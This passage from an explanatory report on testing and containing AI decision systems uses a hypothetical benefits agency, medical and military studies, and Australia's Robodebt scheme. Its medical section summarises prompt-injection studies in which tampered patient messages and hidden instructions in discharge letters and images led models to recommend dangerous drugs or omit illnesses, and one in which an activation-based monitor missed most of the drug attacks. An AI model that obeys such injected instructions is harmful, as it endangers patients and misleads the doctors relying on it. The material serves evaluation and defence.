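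Medicine has some of the most detailed measurements. *Vulnerability of Large Language Models to Prompt Injection When Providing Medical Advice* (Lee, Jun and colleagues, 2025) reports on 216 simulated conversations between patients and three small commercial models. In half of them, software altered the patient's message before it reached the model, sometimes adding fabricated evidence for a dangerous drug. The models gave the unsafe recommendation in 102 of the 108 altered conversations (94.4%), compared with 4 of the 108 unaltered ones.

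The researchers then tried a refined attack on GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude 4.5 Sonnet, which were leading models in October 2025. In 14 of 15 attempts, the model recommended thalidomide, a drug that causes severe birth defects, for a pregnant patient. This test was tiny, and the models are now more than a year old. No doctor, pharmacist or real patient took part in either experiment, so the results show how often the attacks fooled the models but not how often they would harm patients.

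Hauke, Clusmann and colleagues (2026), in *What the model knows but does not say*, tested whether doctors could tell from a model's answers that someone had manipulated it. They hid instructions in 50 hospital discharge letters and 19 medical images, then gave these to Gemma-3-27B. Some instructions told the model to leave out the patient's illnesses, and others told it to recommend the blood-pressure drug nifedipine. They delivered each instruction in two ways. With the letters, the model recommended nifedipine in 35 of 50 answers under one method, in all 50 under the other, and in none without the attack.

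Two doctors reviewed a sample of 234 answers. They identified most of the manipulated drug recommendations in the image cases, where the model's answer often revealed the attack by citing an "institutional prescribing note". But they flagged almost none of the answers that left out an illness. A doctor who also read the original letter would be more likely to notice the omission, but summaries are largely meant to save that time. A caseworker at the benefits agency who relied on a summary would have the same difficulty noticing that it left out a second income.

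The researchers also tested a monitor that translates the model's internal activity into words for another model to check. It caught 49 of 50 omissions in letters with one delivery method and 45 of 50 with the other, but only 7 of 50 cases of the drug attack that had worked every time. Reporting only the omission results would have made the monitor look far safer than it was.

Other defences also work better on some models than on others. In *Can AI Judge You?* (2026), an audit of AI-assisted hiring, three of four unprotected models frequently obeyed instructions in résumés. Adding a warning and marking the untrusted text significantly reduced this for two models, but another continued to obey. An agency can't assume a defence that worked for one supplier's model will work for another's.

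How often attackers fool a model is also a poor measure of harm. *MPIB* (2026), a collection of 9,697 medical test cases, scores both how often an attack succeeds and how often the answer could harm a patient, and finds that the two can diverge. For instance, a model might obey an attacker's instruction that makes no difference to treatment, or ignore the instruction and still give dangerous advice. The harm scores come from an AI judge reading text, with checks by two clinicians, so they don't measure what would happen to a patient.

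People can prevent some of the harm from bad AI advice. In *Indirect Influences of Artificial Intelligence Advice on Complex Sepsis Treatment Decisions*, Sivaraman, Levin and colleagues (2026) gave 228 US critical-care doctors difficult cases in which an AI's advice was often poor. Doctors who saw simple recommendations chose the best treatment 56.3% of the time, compared with 31.8% if they had followed every recommendation. The advice was bad by accident, and advice from an attacker might be harder to recognise.

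*Doctors vs. Algorithms* (Vinas, Blanco and Matute, 2026) gives less reason for confidence in human review. In its experiments, an AI wrongly classified invented patients as more or less sensitive to a treatment. The doctors then saw patient responses that were enough to reveal the mistake, but they struggled to learn from them. So the agency can't work out the harm from the model's error rate and a general assumption about how well human reviewers catch errors.

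### Running and scoring an end-to-end exercise

An end-to-end exercise follows a threat condition all the way to its effect on a claimant. To test what happens when a payroll feed stops updating, the agency could proceed as follows:

1. Build a working copy of the whole system, so that no real payment depends on the exercise.
2. Load several weeks of realistic claims with known answers and freeze the payroll records partway through.
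3. Ask caseworkers, investigators and payment staff to do their normal jobs, without telling them what will go wrong or when.
4. Record every wrongful hold, when someone first reports a problem, when the wrongful holds stop and when the last affected claimant would get their money.
5. Give the same claims to a similar group of staff without freezing the records.

The last step is needed because the agency wrongly holds about 28 honest claims in an ordinary week, and only wrongful holds beyond that number count against the threat condition.

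The agency also needs people to test the system by imitating attackers, as red teamers did in NIST's ARIA pilot. The pilot's red teamers attacked single AI applications, but the agency's red team should be able to try anything a real fraudster could, including appealing against a hold or telephoning a caseworker.

The agency can then score each exercise on how often the model is fooled, how many people come to harm, how long staff take to notice and how long they take to recover. The following invented results show why it needs all four measures.

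| | Stale payroll feed | Unannounced update |
|---|---|---|
| Test claims that the model newly gets wrong | 30% | 5% |
| Additional wrongful holds per working day | 10 | 2 |
| Working days until someone notices | 3 | 60 |
| Further working days until the additional holds stop | 2 | 5 |
| Additional wrongful holds in total | 50 | 130 |

The stale feed causes model errors six times as often, but the update harms more than twice as many people because nobody notices it for 60 days. The update also exceeds the agency's limit of 50. A more robust model would help in both cases, but the agency would probably gain more from noticing the update sooner. If staff had noticed it within ten days and taken the same five days to respond, the update would have caused 30 additional wrongful holds.

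After the system stops placing wrongful holds, recovery continues until the people already affected get their money. Some of them wait weeks, and an exercise that ends when the software works again will miss that delay.

### Military decision support

Armed forces have long distinguished between two stages of testing, described in the National Academies' *Test and Evaluation of DAF AI-Enabled Systems* (2023), another chapter of the Air Force report. *Developmental testing* checks whether a system meets its technical specifications, and *operational testing* checks whether representative users can accomplish a mission with it under conditions as close as possible to combat.

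The Air Force traditionally tested systems in two stages, finishing the first before starting the second, and a system that passed both could enter service. The National Academies concluded that this sequence fails for AI. A model will meet situations that were missing from its training data, and developers have to keep retraining it, so it needs testing throughout its life. In 2023 the Air Force had no standard, repeatable process for doing this. The National Academies also found that defences built for known attacks didn't work against new ones, and that little was known about how attacks affect people and AI working together.

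DARPA, the US military's research agency, set up the SABER programme to address part of this problem. DARPA's *Sharpening AI warfighting advantage on the battlefield* (2025) explains that researchers had mostly demonstrated attacks in laboratories, with complete control over the data and access to the AI's inner workings. These demonstrations don't necessarily show what an enemy could do in the field. In SIGNAL Media's *DOD Agency Propelling the Evolution of AI Red Teaming*, the programme's manager, Nathaniel Bastian, says testing has been "overly focused on the model" and has neglected the sensors, data links and surroundings that an enemy could also manipulate.

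SABER's plan is a good example of measuring an attack by its effect on a mission. Bastian (2025), in *Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness (SABER)*, sets out two nine-month exercises, the first with a self-driving ground vehicle and the second with a drone. A red team tries to slow the vehicle down or make the drone's mission fail. Each exercise has experiments at the end of months 1, 3, 6 and 9, so that the red team can improve between them. Its effectiveness, *R*, is

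*R* = 1 / (*aP* + *bT* + *cC*)

Here *P* is the vehicle's performance under attack divided by its normal performance, *T* and *C* are the time and cost of producing the attack on a standard scale, and the weights *a*, *b* and *c* sum to 1. A quick, cheap attack that does a lot of damage gives a high *R*. The target is for *R* to rise 20% above its starting value by the third experiment, with a goal of 40% by the fourth.

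Suppose an attack slows a vehicle from 20 km/h to 8 km/h, so *P* is 0.4. If *T* is 0.5, *C* is 0.3 and the weights are equal, *R* is 2.5. If the red team then learns to prepare the same attack faster and *T* falls to 0.2, *R* rises to 3.3. That puts the red team well over its 20% target, even though the attack still slows the vehicle only to 8 km/h.

This is reasonable for a programme meant to build a good red team, and the effort an attack takes does matter, because easier attacks are likely to be more common. But a commander who wants to know whether supplies will arrive needs a separate figure for the vehicle's speed under attack. The benefits agency should likewise record the effort an attack took separately from the number of people harmed.

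Companies began receiving SABER contracts in 2026. Military Aerospace's *BAE Systems to help defend military artificial intelligence (AI) from data poisoning* (2026) reports a $3.9 million award in February. In May, Kitware (2026), a software company, announced a two-year, $4 million contract that includes field tests of ground and air systems. The programme's full results therefore probably won't be available for some time. DARPA's *SABER* page still describes the operational security risks of battlefield AI as "largely unknown".

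SABER covers autonomous vehicles and aircraft, but not software that recommends targets or courses of action to a commander, which is closer to what the benefits agency uses. US policy has a similar gap, according to *AI Decision Support Systems*, a 2026 Institute for AI Policy and Strategy memo by Rosen and Anderson-Samways. The Pentagon's main policy on autonomous weapons, Directive 3000.09, requires testing under realistic conditions that include an adversary's actions. But it doesn't cover systems that only advise, because policymakers have presumed that these leave the judgment to a human.

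Rosen and Anderson-Samways think this presumption is wrong, since the system has already chosen which options the human sees. They describe several ways the system could fail. An enemy could feed it false sensor data or tamper with the model so that it misbehaves only in particular circumstances. Even without enemy interference, it could understate likely civilian casualties because its operators prefer low estimates, or recommend escalation too readily. Commanders under time pressure could also accept its advice without checking it, and lose the skill to do so.

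The memo's evidence for the technical failures comes from experiments with advanced models, and it argues only that such failures could plausibly occur in military use. This justifies testing for them but doesn't show how common they are. Congress has required a standard framework for assessing military AI. Until it is ready, Rosen and Anderson-Samways want the Pentagon to pay for more testing, including exercises on realistic simulated ranges with time pressure and a risk of escalation.

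Such an exercise might start from an accidental gap in the data. Suppose cloud has blocked new satellite images of a village for two days, and families have moved into a building that was empty in the last ones. The system ranks the building as a target and estimates that no civilians are inside. The required outcome is that the commander doesn't approve a strike on it. Testing the image software alone wouldn't reveal the problem, because the software correctly describes the old images. The exercise has to include the analyst, the military lawyer and the commander, working at their usual pace, to find out whether anyone notices the date on the images in time.

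### What a list of tests can't cover

A capable adversary can read the same research as the testers and try an attack they didn't test. Passing the tests may even do harm if it makes an agency less careful. The National Academies' findings on new attacks and hidden triggers support this objection, as do the results for the monitor that caught almost every omission but missed most of the successful drug attacks.

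Tests can still put an upper limit on the risk from a known condition. If 300 independent attempts at one kind of attack all fail, the agency can be 95% confident that fewer than about 1% of such attempts would succeed. This result applies only to attempts like those tested, and a 1% success rate can still be a serious risk if attackers can try repeatedly. A fraudster with a 1% chance per attempt has a 63% chance of succeeding at least once in 100 attempts. The agency should therefore limit or monitor repeated attempts rather than rely on the success rate alone.

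The agency can test its response to attacks that nobody has thought of. It could replace the model's scores with bad ones in the working copy of the system, then measure how many honest claims caseworkers hold before somebody intervenes. The result would apply to any attack that produced similar scores. The agency can then reduce the damage, whatever the cause, through *containment*, meaning measures that limit how many people a failure harms and how severe, lasting and irreversible the harm is.

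This is a good answer for the benefits agency, which can lift a hold and pay the money, though some families may already have suffered lasting harm. It is much weaker for an air strike, which no one can reverse, so the safeguards have to work before the commander approves the strike.

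## Limiting the harm when the system fails

Some faults will get past every test the agency runs, and how many people they harm depends largely on the agency's preparations. Bloomfield and Rushby describe four states that engineers plan for: the system is working, it is in error but has not yet caused a loss, it has moved to a safe or minimum-loss state, or it has failed and caused a loss. Containment makes the safe state easier to reach and the loss smaller. At the agency, the error might be a model flagging far too many honest claims, the safe state would be suspending new holds, and the loss would be families missing their rent.

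Each containment measure has drawbacks and can fail in its own way. Bloomfield and Rushby give the example of engineers who add a fire-suppression system to an aircraft's electronics bay and must then consider what happens if that system fails.

### Working out the size of a failure

The number of additional people harmed is the excess rate of harm multiplied by the time taken to stop it. In a normal week, the agency places about 52 holds, of which 24 stop a fraud and 28 are wrongful. If a faulty update quadruples the wrongful holds to 111 a week without changing the number of frauds stopped, it adds 83 wrongful holds a week, or about 1,000 over twelve weeks.

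The agency could cap holds at 80 a week. Without the cap, the faulty system would produce 135 holds a week, 82% of them on honest claims. If the same percentage of the 80 capped holds were on honest claims, about 66 a week would be wrongful, 38 more than usual. If staff also stopped the fault after two weeks instead of twelve, the system would harm about 76 more people than usual in total.

| | Fault lasts 12 weeks | Fault lasts 2 weeks |
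|---|---|---|
| Additional wrongful holds without a cap | about 1,000 | 166 |
| Additional wrongful holds with a cap of 80 a week | 455 | 76 |
| Additional frauds paid because of the cap | 118 | 20 |

Stopping the fault ten weeks sooner does more good than the cap, but the cap works from the first day, before anyone knows about the fault. Each week during the failure, the cap spares 45 honest claimants but lets through about 10 frauds that the agency would otherwise have stopped. It does more good than harm if sparing one honest claimant is worth more than about 22% as much as stopping one fraud.

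In ordinary weeks the cap of 80 holds has almost no effect, because caseworkers place only 52. But if layoffs doubled the number of claims, caseworkers would want to place about 104 holds a week, and 11 more frauds a week would get through because of the cap, even though nothing was broken. Capping the share of claims on hold at about 4.2% instead would avoid this.

A cap's benefit also depends on which claims caseworkers hold. If they start with the highest scores, and the faulty update gives those scores to honest claims, all 80 holds could be wrongful. The cap would then spare only 31 honest claimants a week, and the agency would stop no fraud.

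### Other ways to contain a failure

With a staged rollout, the agency would try the update on a random 5% of claims first. The same fault would then add about 4 wrongful holds a week instead of 83. After four weeks, the trial group would have about 27 holds instead of the usual 10, which is hard to miss. But an update that increased wrongful holds by a fifth would add only about one over the same four weeks, and nobody would notice. A small trial also can't reveal problems that appear only at full scale, such as an overloaded telephone line.

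The agency could also refer uncertain cases to people, for example by sending claims that score near the cut-off to a second caseworker. This takes staff time, and it works only if the model's errors tend to fall near the cut-off. A faulty update might score honest claims as near-certain frauds, and none of them would get a second look. It might also push so many claims close to the cut-off that the reviewers have to rush.

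Provisional decisions reduce the harm to each person. If the 76 additional people each wait six weeks for an investigation, they go without 456 weeks of payments in total. If every hold instead expires after two weeks unless an investigator writes down a reason to extend it, the total could fall to 152 weeks. The time limit won't help if extending a hold takes one click and staff extend them all. The agency could also pay half the benefit during a hold. But in a normal week, seven of every 15 held claims are fraudulent, so almost half of those payments would go to fraudsters, and the agency might never get the money back.

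An independent monitor watches the system from outside and switches to a simpler, trusted method when something looks wrong. *End-to-End Trustworthy AI Engineering Lifecycle for Critical Systems*, a white paper from the aerospace and defence company Thales, lists responses ranging from an alert to switching to a backup or reducing what the system does. The monitor doesn't need information about how the model works. Bloomfield and Rushby compare this to checking an animal's health by its temperature, breathing and heart rate.

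The agency's monitor could track the number and length of holds in each region, and switch back to the old process if either left its normal range. A false alarm would do fairly little harm. For each week on the old process, the agency would stop about 9 fewer frauds but wrongly hold 16 fewer honest claims. The bigger weakness is that the monitor would miss a fault that put the wrong people on hold in the usual numbers. Bloomfield and Rushby recommend this kind of guard where checking a result is easier than producing it, but checking whether a claimant is honest is about as hard as making the original decision.

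The old process is a fallback only if enough people can still run it. Caseworkers now review about 96 flagged claims a week, which takes 48 hours at 30 minutes each. If the model failed and they had to read all 1,900 or so claims that arrive each week, they would need about 960 hours, or 26 full-time staff. So the agency needs a simple rule for choosing which claims to read, and it has to pay for caseworkers to practise using that rule regularly, even in years when nothing goes wrong.

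Finally, somebody must have the authority to stop the system. A stop rule names the trigger, the person who must act and the conditions for restarting. For example, the head of payments might have to suspend new holds on the day the weekly total reaches 80, and could resume them only after an outside team had found and fixed the cause. While holds are suspended, the agency pays about 24 frauds a week that it would normally stop. The head of payments, like the official who sets the thresholds, should therefore answer for wrongful holds as well as fraud losses. Otherwise, he or she will be tempted to delay the suspension.

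A system that has no replacement is also hard to stop. *Access to Welfare Justice after the Robodebt Royal Commission* (Carney, 2026) gives the example of Universal Credit, the UK's main benefit for people of working age. Its rules caused large swings in payments to people with irregular earnings, but the government refused to change the rules, partly because rebuilding the system would have cost too much.

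### When several checks miss the same error

Several checks in a row give much less protection when one shared fault can defeat them all, a problem engineers call *common-cause failure*. Suppose three checks each miss 10% of errors. If their misses are unrelated, all three miss only 0.1% (0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1), or 1 error in 1,000. If a shared fault defeats all three in 5% of cases, each check could still miss only 10% of errors overall, but together they would miss about 5%, or 50 in 1,000.

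The agency could have many such shared faults:

- An employer reports wages under the wrong person's name, and the model, the caseworker and the appeals officer all read that record.
- The agency adds a second model as a cross-check, but it learned from the same past investigations as the first.
- The monitor uses the same outdated payroll feed as the model.
- Every caseworker follows the same mistaken guidance on what counts as income.

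A fourth check with the same weakness would leave the combined miss rate at about 5%. A check without that weakness would reduce it to about 0.5% if it missed 10% of errors, and to 1.5% if it missed 30%. A mediocre check with its own source of information, such as a phone call to the claimant, can therefore reduce the miss rate more than an excellent check that relies on the same file.

Bloomfield and Rushby think diverse backups probably make a system considerably safer, but that the gain is very hard to measure because engineers can't simply assume that failures are independent. Thales applies the use of diverse backups to engineering work. If an AI tool drafts the requirements for a critical system, people or a dissimilar tool should check them.

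An appeal can have the same fault as the original decision. An opinion article in The New Daily (2026) describes an Australian automated assessment in which a reviewer can only order a reassessment by the same system. If the system applied a wrong rule the first time, it will presumably apply it again.

### Robodebt

Australia's Robodebt scheme, which used a fixed rule and no machine learning, had almost none of these measures. A royal commission investigated it, and Tasmanian Times' *Report of the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme* (2023) reprints the overview of the commission's findings.

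The Department of Human Services wanted to recover money from people who had under-reported their earnings while on benefits. It compared the earnings recipients had declared with the income their employers had reported to the tax office, often as one figure for the whole year. If someone didn't explain a discrepancy, or confirmed the employer's figure, the system spread that income evenly over the period it covered. Where this average was too high for the benefit paid in a fortnight, the department demanded money back, sometimes with a 10% penalty.

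By law, however, a person's benefit depended on their actual earnings in each fortnight. Suppose someone earned A$2,000 a fortnight for half the year, then lost the job and correctly claimed benefits for the other half. Averaging would assign A$1,000 to every fortnight, including the 13 with no earnings. In the University of Sydney's *Unraveling Robodebt* (2023), Carney says the department's own data showed that only 7% of recipients had stable fortnightly earnings.

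The department had previously reviewed about 20,000 files a year, choosing those with the largest discrepancies. After the full launch in September 2016, it sent 20,000 notifications a week. People had to account for earnings from up to five years earlier, although the department had told them on its website to keep payslips for only six months. The letters left out the compliance team's telephone number so that people would respond online.

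By late January 2017, the online system had used averaging to raise debts against 99,404 people. The press had reported demonstrably wrong debts, families who received demands at Christmas and a young man's suicide. The royal commission concluded that the government should have abandoned or drastically revised the scheme at that point. Carney puts the final totals at 794,000 debts against 526,000 people, so stopping then could have spared roughly four in five of those affected.

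In 2014, before the scheme began, lawyers at the Department of Social Services, which was responsible for benefits policy, warned that averaging might be inconsistent with the law. But the proposal that went to cabinet in 2015 didn't mention averaging and said that no change in the law was necessary. The National Anti-Corruption Commission's *Operation Myrtleford* (2026) found that one official had intentionally misled colleagues who were preparing the proposal.

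The department paused the scheme in January 2017 while the Commonwealth Ombudsman investigated it. When the Ombudsman asked about earlier legal advice, officials provided the 2014 advice but falsely said the department had since changed the scheme's design. In April, the Ombudsman reported that the scheme's rules accurately reflected the law, and the scheme resumed. The National Anti-Corruption Commission found that a second official had intentionally misled the Ombudsman. It made both findings on the balance of probabilities, and said there was not enough admissible evidence to prove a crime.

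This was a common-cause failure. The Ombudsman was supposed to be an independent check, but it relied on the departments' account of why the scheme was lawful. Ministers then cited the Ombudsman's report as proof that their critics were wrong.

Tribunal members also ruled against the scheme about 210 times, according to Carney. The government never appealed, although an appeal would have brought the rulings into public view. The department dealt with each person's debt separately and kept using averaging for everyone else. The New Daily's *Official never read key robodebt ruling* (2023) reports that the official in charge of internal reviews admitted never reading an important 2017 ruling. In 2018, an outside law firm drafted advice that averaging was unlawful, but nobody had the advice finalised or acted on it. The government did not stop relying solely on averaging until November 2019,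 after its most senior legal adviser had rejected the practice and while it was settling a court case.

| Containment measure | What happened under Robodebt |
|---|---|
| Referral to people | The department removed the officer who used to check each file and ask employers for details |
| Cap | Notifications rose from about 1,000 people in the last part of the trial to 20,000 a week |
| Provisional decision | A person's silence could turn a discrepancy into a debt, which the government could take from a tax refund |
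| Manual fallback | The online system worked so badly that the department had to bring in large numbers of temporary staff |
| Staged rollout | The department ran pilots in 2015 but launched the full system without properly evaluating them |
| Stop rule | The pause in January 2017 ended with averaging still in place |
| Appeal | A successful appeal could cancel one debt but didn't change the rule |

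Some of these measures were formally in place. The pilots had shown that only about 40% of people made contact, so the department could have predicted that most debts would be based on averaging alone. A staged rollout limits the harm from a failure only if somebody reviews the results and can stop the rollout.

It is also doubtful that a better stop rule would have helped, since officials who hid legal advice might have ignored the rule too. Measures that don't depend on anyone's good faith would have had a better chance. For instance, if the software couldn't issue more than 1,000 notifications a week without outside approval, someone would have had to defend the scheme to an outsider before expanding it.

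The government eventually refunded A$746 million to about 381,000 people and wrote off A$1.751 billion in debts. It had expected the whole package of benefit measures to save A$1.7 billion over five years. SBS News' *Robodebt victims share in millions as Australia's largest-ever class action settlement approved* (2026) puts the total cost to the government at more than A$2.4 billion after several class actions.

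### Appeals and repayment

Appeals put the work of correcting a mistake on the person it harmed, and they correct only the mistakes that people contest. Robodebt illustrates both problems. Carney calculates that only one in 2,000 of the debts, or about 400, reached the external tribunal. There were around 210 rulings against the scheme, so the few people who got that far had a good chance of winning.

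Carney blames the two internal reviews people had to go through before they could apply to the tribunal, and the department's delays in making the formal decisions that would have given them a right to appeal. Carney also blames the debt notices, which didn't explain how the debt was calculated and so made it hard for people to know what to dispute.

At the invented agency, 1,440 claimants have their claims wrongly held. If a tenth of them appealed and all won, the other 1,296 would get nothing from the appeals process. Managers who counted only successful appeals as mistakes would think the agency wrongly held about 0.15% of honest claims, when the true rate is 1.5%.

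Appeals are still worth having, even apart from the argument that people have a right to a hearing. Claimants know things that no one at the agency knows, such as when a job actually ended. An appeal that considers this evidence is one of the few checks that don't rely on the same records as the model. The agency should keep appeals but do more of the work itself.

The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023) recommended giving people affected by automated decisions a clear path to review and a plain explanation of how the process works. It said the government should not pursue a debt while someone is disputing it, unless the law expressly allows this. It also recommended publishing important tribunal rulings and bringing them to senior officials' attention, so that one person's successful appeal could help others.

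The agency could also repay people who never appealed. If 8 of the 76 people harmed by the faulty update appeal, and the first case reveals the cause, the agency could find and pay the other 68. To do this, it needs to record which model version and which data contributed to each hold. The Australian department hadn't labelled its Robodebt cases, so to count those that reached the tribunal, staff had to search files by hand for suspiciously steady fortnightly earnings.

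Australia has since replaced the tribunal, and the new one can refer systemic problems to ministers and heads of departments. In 2023, Carney thought the government's planned reforms would guarantee that nothing like Robodebt happened again, but by 2026 he was more worried. He considers the new powers a real improvement but far from sufficient, because so few wrong decisions reach the tribunal. He points to a later automated system that cancelled jobseekers' payments. Parts of it had been unlawful since April 2022, but the tribunal didn't detect this, and the responsible department was slow to pause the cancellations.

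Compensation for a wrongful debt can count as income, which could reduce a person's next benefit payment. AAP News' *Compensation payouts to robodebt victims to be tax free* reports on a planned law that would exempt compensation for about 125,000 people from tax and from the income tests for benefits.

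## Designing a study of end-to-end outcomes

Even with good safeguards, the agency doesn't know whether claimants do better under the AI-supported system than under its present practice. To find out, it has to study real claims. It could rerun old files in a few days or conduct a randomised trial that takes years. The quicker designs depend on more assumptions, some of which the agency can't check.

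### Replaying past cases

The cheapest study runs the model on old cases and compares its recommendations with what happened. This harms nobody and can quickly rule out a model that does badly even on familiar cases. But it can't show how people would have responded to the recommendations, and many of the outcomes it needs don't exist.

Bail is the standard example of *selective labels*, a problem in which a decision determines which outcomes anyone can observe, so errors of one kind stay hidden. After an arrest, a judge may release the defendant without a deposit or set cash bail, and defendants who can't pay wait for trial in jail. The court learns whether released defendants come back for trial, but nobody observes how those held in jail would have behaved if released.

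The bail records in *Simple rules for complex decisions* (2017) illustrate the size of the gap. Judges released 69% of defendants without bail, and 15% of those, or about 10% of all defendants, failed to appear. The records don't show how the other 31% would have behaved without bail. If everyone were released without bail, the overall failure rate could therefore be anywhere from about 10%, if all of that 31% appeared, to about 41%, if none did.

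Analysts usually narrow this range by assuming that detained defendants would have behaved like released ones with similar records. But judges see things that the records omit. *Algorithmic Decision Making in the Presence of Unmeasured Confounding* (2018) gives the example of demeanour. A defendant who seems responsible may be more likely to be released and more likely to return to court, so the people left in jail would be riskier than their records suggest. Analysts can calculate how strong such a hidden factor would have to be to overturn a conclusion, but not whether one that strong exists.

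Comparing judges can fill in some of the missing outcomes. *Learning with Selectively Labeled Data from Multiple Decision-makers* (2023) describes studies that rely on courts assigning cases to judges roughly at random. Suppose a strict judge releases 60 of every 100 defendants and 6 fail to appear, while a lenient judge releases 80 and 12 fail to appear. If the lenient judge releases everyone the strict one would, the extra 20 defendants account for 6 failures, a rate of 30%.

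That still leaves the 20 whom even the lenient judge detains. Some defendants may never be released. *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency* (2018) gives the example of people arrested for murder in New Hampshire. One remedy is to assume that people whom judges consistently detain would have behaved badly if released, but this takes for granted that judges are right whenever they agree. *Confronting Label Indeterminacy in Automated Bail Decisions* (2026) points out that every method of filling in the missing outcomes depends on unverifiable assumptions.

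The benefits agency has the same problem in reverse. It investigates only the claims it holds, so it never learns which paid claims were fraudulent. No real agency could get the invented example's figure of 740 paid frauds from its own records. Unlike a court, however, the agency can pay a claim and still investigate it. Investigating a random sample of 2,000 paid claims in the example would reveal about 15 frauds.

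### Shadow running

In shadow running, the model scores live claims, but its output doesn't affect any decisions. The agency can see whether the data arrive on time, how many claims the model flags in a week and how often its results differ from those of the current process. The agency may also notice changes in the caseload that wouldn't appear in old files. The Dutch hospital with the sepsis model was at this stage.

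Shadow running doesn't solve the problem of selective labels, because the existing process still determines which outcomes anyone observes. It also doesn't show how caseworkers would use the flags. If they can see the flags, even unofficially, the system is no longer running in shadow.

Hiding the output becomes hard to defend when it could save someone. If researchers had good reason to trust a sepsis alarm, they couldn't ethically keep it from a baby's doctors just to complete the study. Researchers should agree in advance who will look at the output and what would make them intervene.

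### Before-and-after comparison and staggered introduction

A before-and-after comparison is the simplest design that includes the people who use the system. The agency switches the system on and compares this year's results with last year's. Other things also change between the two years, so it is hard to attribute a difference in results to the system.

*Evaluation of Pretrial Justice System Reforms That Use the Public Safety Assessment* (Redcross, Henderson and colleagues, 2019), a report for the research organisation MDRC, studied bail reforms in Mecklenburg County, North Carolina. In 2014, the county replaced its existing risk score with the Public Safety Assessment (PSA), which estimates the risk that a defendant will miss court or commit a new crime. The county released more defendants and saw no increase in missed court dates or new charges. This is good evidence about the reforms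 as a package, but the county also changed other policies, so it is hard to tell how much the PSA contributed.

A comparison group helps show how much of a change the system caused. Suppose honest claimants' average wait for payment falls from 20 days to 15 in offices that adopt the new system, and from 20 to 17 in offices that haven't yet adopted it. A before-and-after comparison of the adopting offices would attribute the whole five-day drop to the system, but the wait there would probably have fallen by three days anyway.

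Introducing the system in stages provides a comparison group. If the agency has 20 offices, it could introduce the system in five at a time, three months apart, in random order. At each stage, the offices still waiting show what would have happened without the system. The random order matters because, if managers could volunteer, the keenest offices would go first, and they might have improved anyway.

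This design suits an agency that has already decided to introduce the system in every office but can't do so simultaneously. It is less suitable for deciding whether to introduce the system. Under its standard, the agency measures outcomes twelve months after each claim, but on this timetable every office would have the system after nine months. To learn from the first five offices before exposing everyone else, the agency would need longer gaps or measures that give earlier results.

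If the agency has serious doubts about safety, introducing the system in every office at once is the worst choice, because all claimants would face the risk before there was any evidence. Sometimes, though, a new law takes effect everywhere on the same day and the agency has no alternative.

### Randomisation

In a randomised trial, chance determines which decisions the AI informs. The cases decided with and without the AI therefore differ only by chance, even in characteristics that nobody recorded. With enough cases, these chance differences become small, and any larger difference in outcomes is probably due to the AI.

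Some people object to random assignment because it lets chance affect someone's liberty or income. The usual answer is that nobody yet knows which group will do better, and a person still makes every decision. That answer fails if there is already good evidence that one option is worse. It also wouldn't justify denying half of the claimants something they are owed, such as an appeal.

The agency could randomise claims, caseworkers or whole offices.

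| What the agency randomises | Main advantage | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Claims | Thousands of claims make the two groups very similar | The same caseworkers work with and without the AI, and may carry habits from one to the other |
| Caseworkers | Each caseworker works in one way throughout | Caseworkers differ in skill and talk to each other, so the trial needs a lot of them |
| Offices | The trial includes local queues, managers and habits | With few offices, the groups may differ by luck |

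### Measuring the difference between two unknown error rates

In *Does AI help humans make better decisions?*, Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues (2025) proved that a randomised trial can measure how AI advice changes the rate of wrong bail decisions, even though randomisation doesn't reveal how a detained person would have behaved if released. They count two kinds of error: releasing someone who then misses court or commits a crime, and setting cash bail for someone who would have behaved well without it.

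Their result needs the following assumptions:

- Chance decides which cases come with advice, and every case could have fallen into either group. The chance may depend on recorded facts about the case.
- The advice affects the defendant only through the judge's decision. A judge who told a defendant about a high risk score might change that person's behaviour directly.
- Advice in one case doesn't affect the decision in another.

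They don't have to assume that the records contain everything that influenced the judge, which is the weak point in replaying past cases.

Here is an invented trial with judges who decide some cases with AI advice and others without it.

| | Without advice | With advice |
|---|---|---|
| Released and behaved well | 60% | 64% |
| Released and failed | 15% | 14% |
| Given cash bail | 25% | 22% |

Let *g* be the percentage of all defendants who would behave well if released. Nobody knows *g*, but because chance formed the two groups, it is the same in both, apart from luck. Everyone who would behave well is either released or given bail unnecessarily. Unnecessary bail is therefore *g* − 60 without advice and *g* − 64 with it. Adding the people who were released and failed gives the two error rates:

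error rate without advice = 15 + (*g* − 60) = *g* − 45

error rate with advice = 14 + (*g* − 64) = *g* − 50

The advice reduces the error rate by 5 percentage points whatever the value of *g*, because *g* cancels when one error rate is subtracted from the other. The rates themselves remain unknown, since *g* could be anywhere from 64% to 85%. The error rate without advice could therefore be anywhere from 19% to 40%.

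The agency could use the same argument to compare its present practice with the AI-supported system, even though it doesn't know how much fraud it receives. Suppose it randomly assigns half of its 100,000 claims to each, and each half contains *f* frauds.

| | Present practice | AI-supported system |
|---|---|---|
| Honest claims held | 300 | 720 |
| Frauds stopped | 400 | 630 |
| Frauds paid | *f* − 400 | *f* − 630 |
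| Total errors | *f* − 100 | *f* + 90 |

The AI-supported system makes 190 more errors whatever *f* is. That is 380 more per 100,000 claims, which matches the gap in net benefit when a wrongful hold and a missed fraud count equally. But the calculation requires investigators to determine correctly whether each held claim is fraudulent. If they wrongly confirm fraud against honest claimants, the trial will count those mistakes, which are among the agency's worst, as successes.

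A trial of this kind gives less information about how the AI would do alone, because it never makes the final decision. When the AI and the judge agree, both are right or both are wrong. When the AI recommends bail and the judge releases the defendant, the outcome shows which was right. But when the judge sets bail for someone the AI would release, the trial can't show which was right. Ben-Michael and colleagues therefore calculate a range for the difference between the AI and the judge. The range is narrow if such cases are rare.

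### The Dane County bail trial

Ben-Michael and colleagues applied this method to a trial of the PSA in Dane County, Wisconsin. The PSA uses nine facts about a defendant's age and criminal record, and a local formula turns its scores into a recommendation for release or cash bail. The judge received the recommendation in a randomly chosen half of hearings. The published analysis covers 1,891 first arrests, about 40% of the cases in the trial, and is meant to illustrate the method rather than report final results.

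When the judge didn't see the recommendation, the decision differed from it in 30.1% of cases. Seeing the recommendation raised agreement by 5.6 percentage points. The counts are in an earlier version of the paper (Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues, 2024).

| | Judge without the PSA (943 cases) | Judge with the PSA (948 cases) |
|---|---|---|
| Both favoured release | 510 | 543 |
| Both favoured cash bail | 149 | 173 |
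| Judge released, PSA favoured bail | 195 | 162 |
| Judge set bail, PSA favoured release | 89 | 70 |

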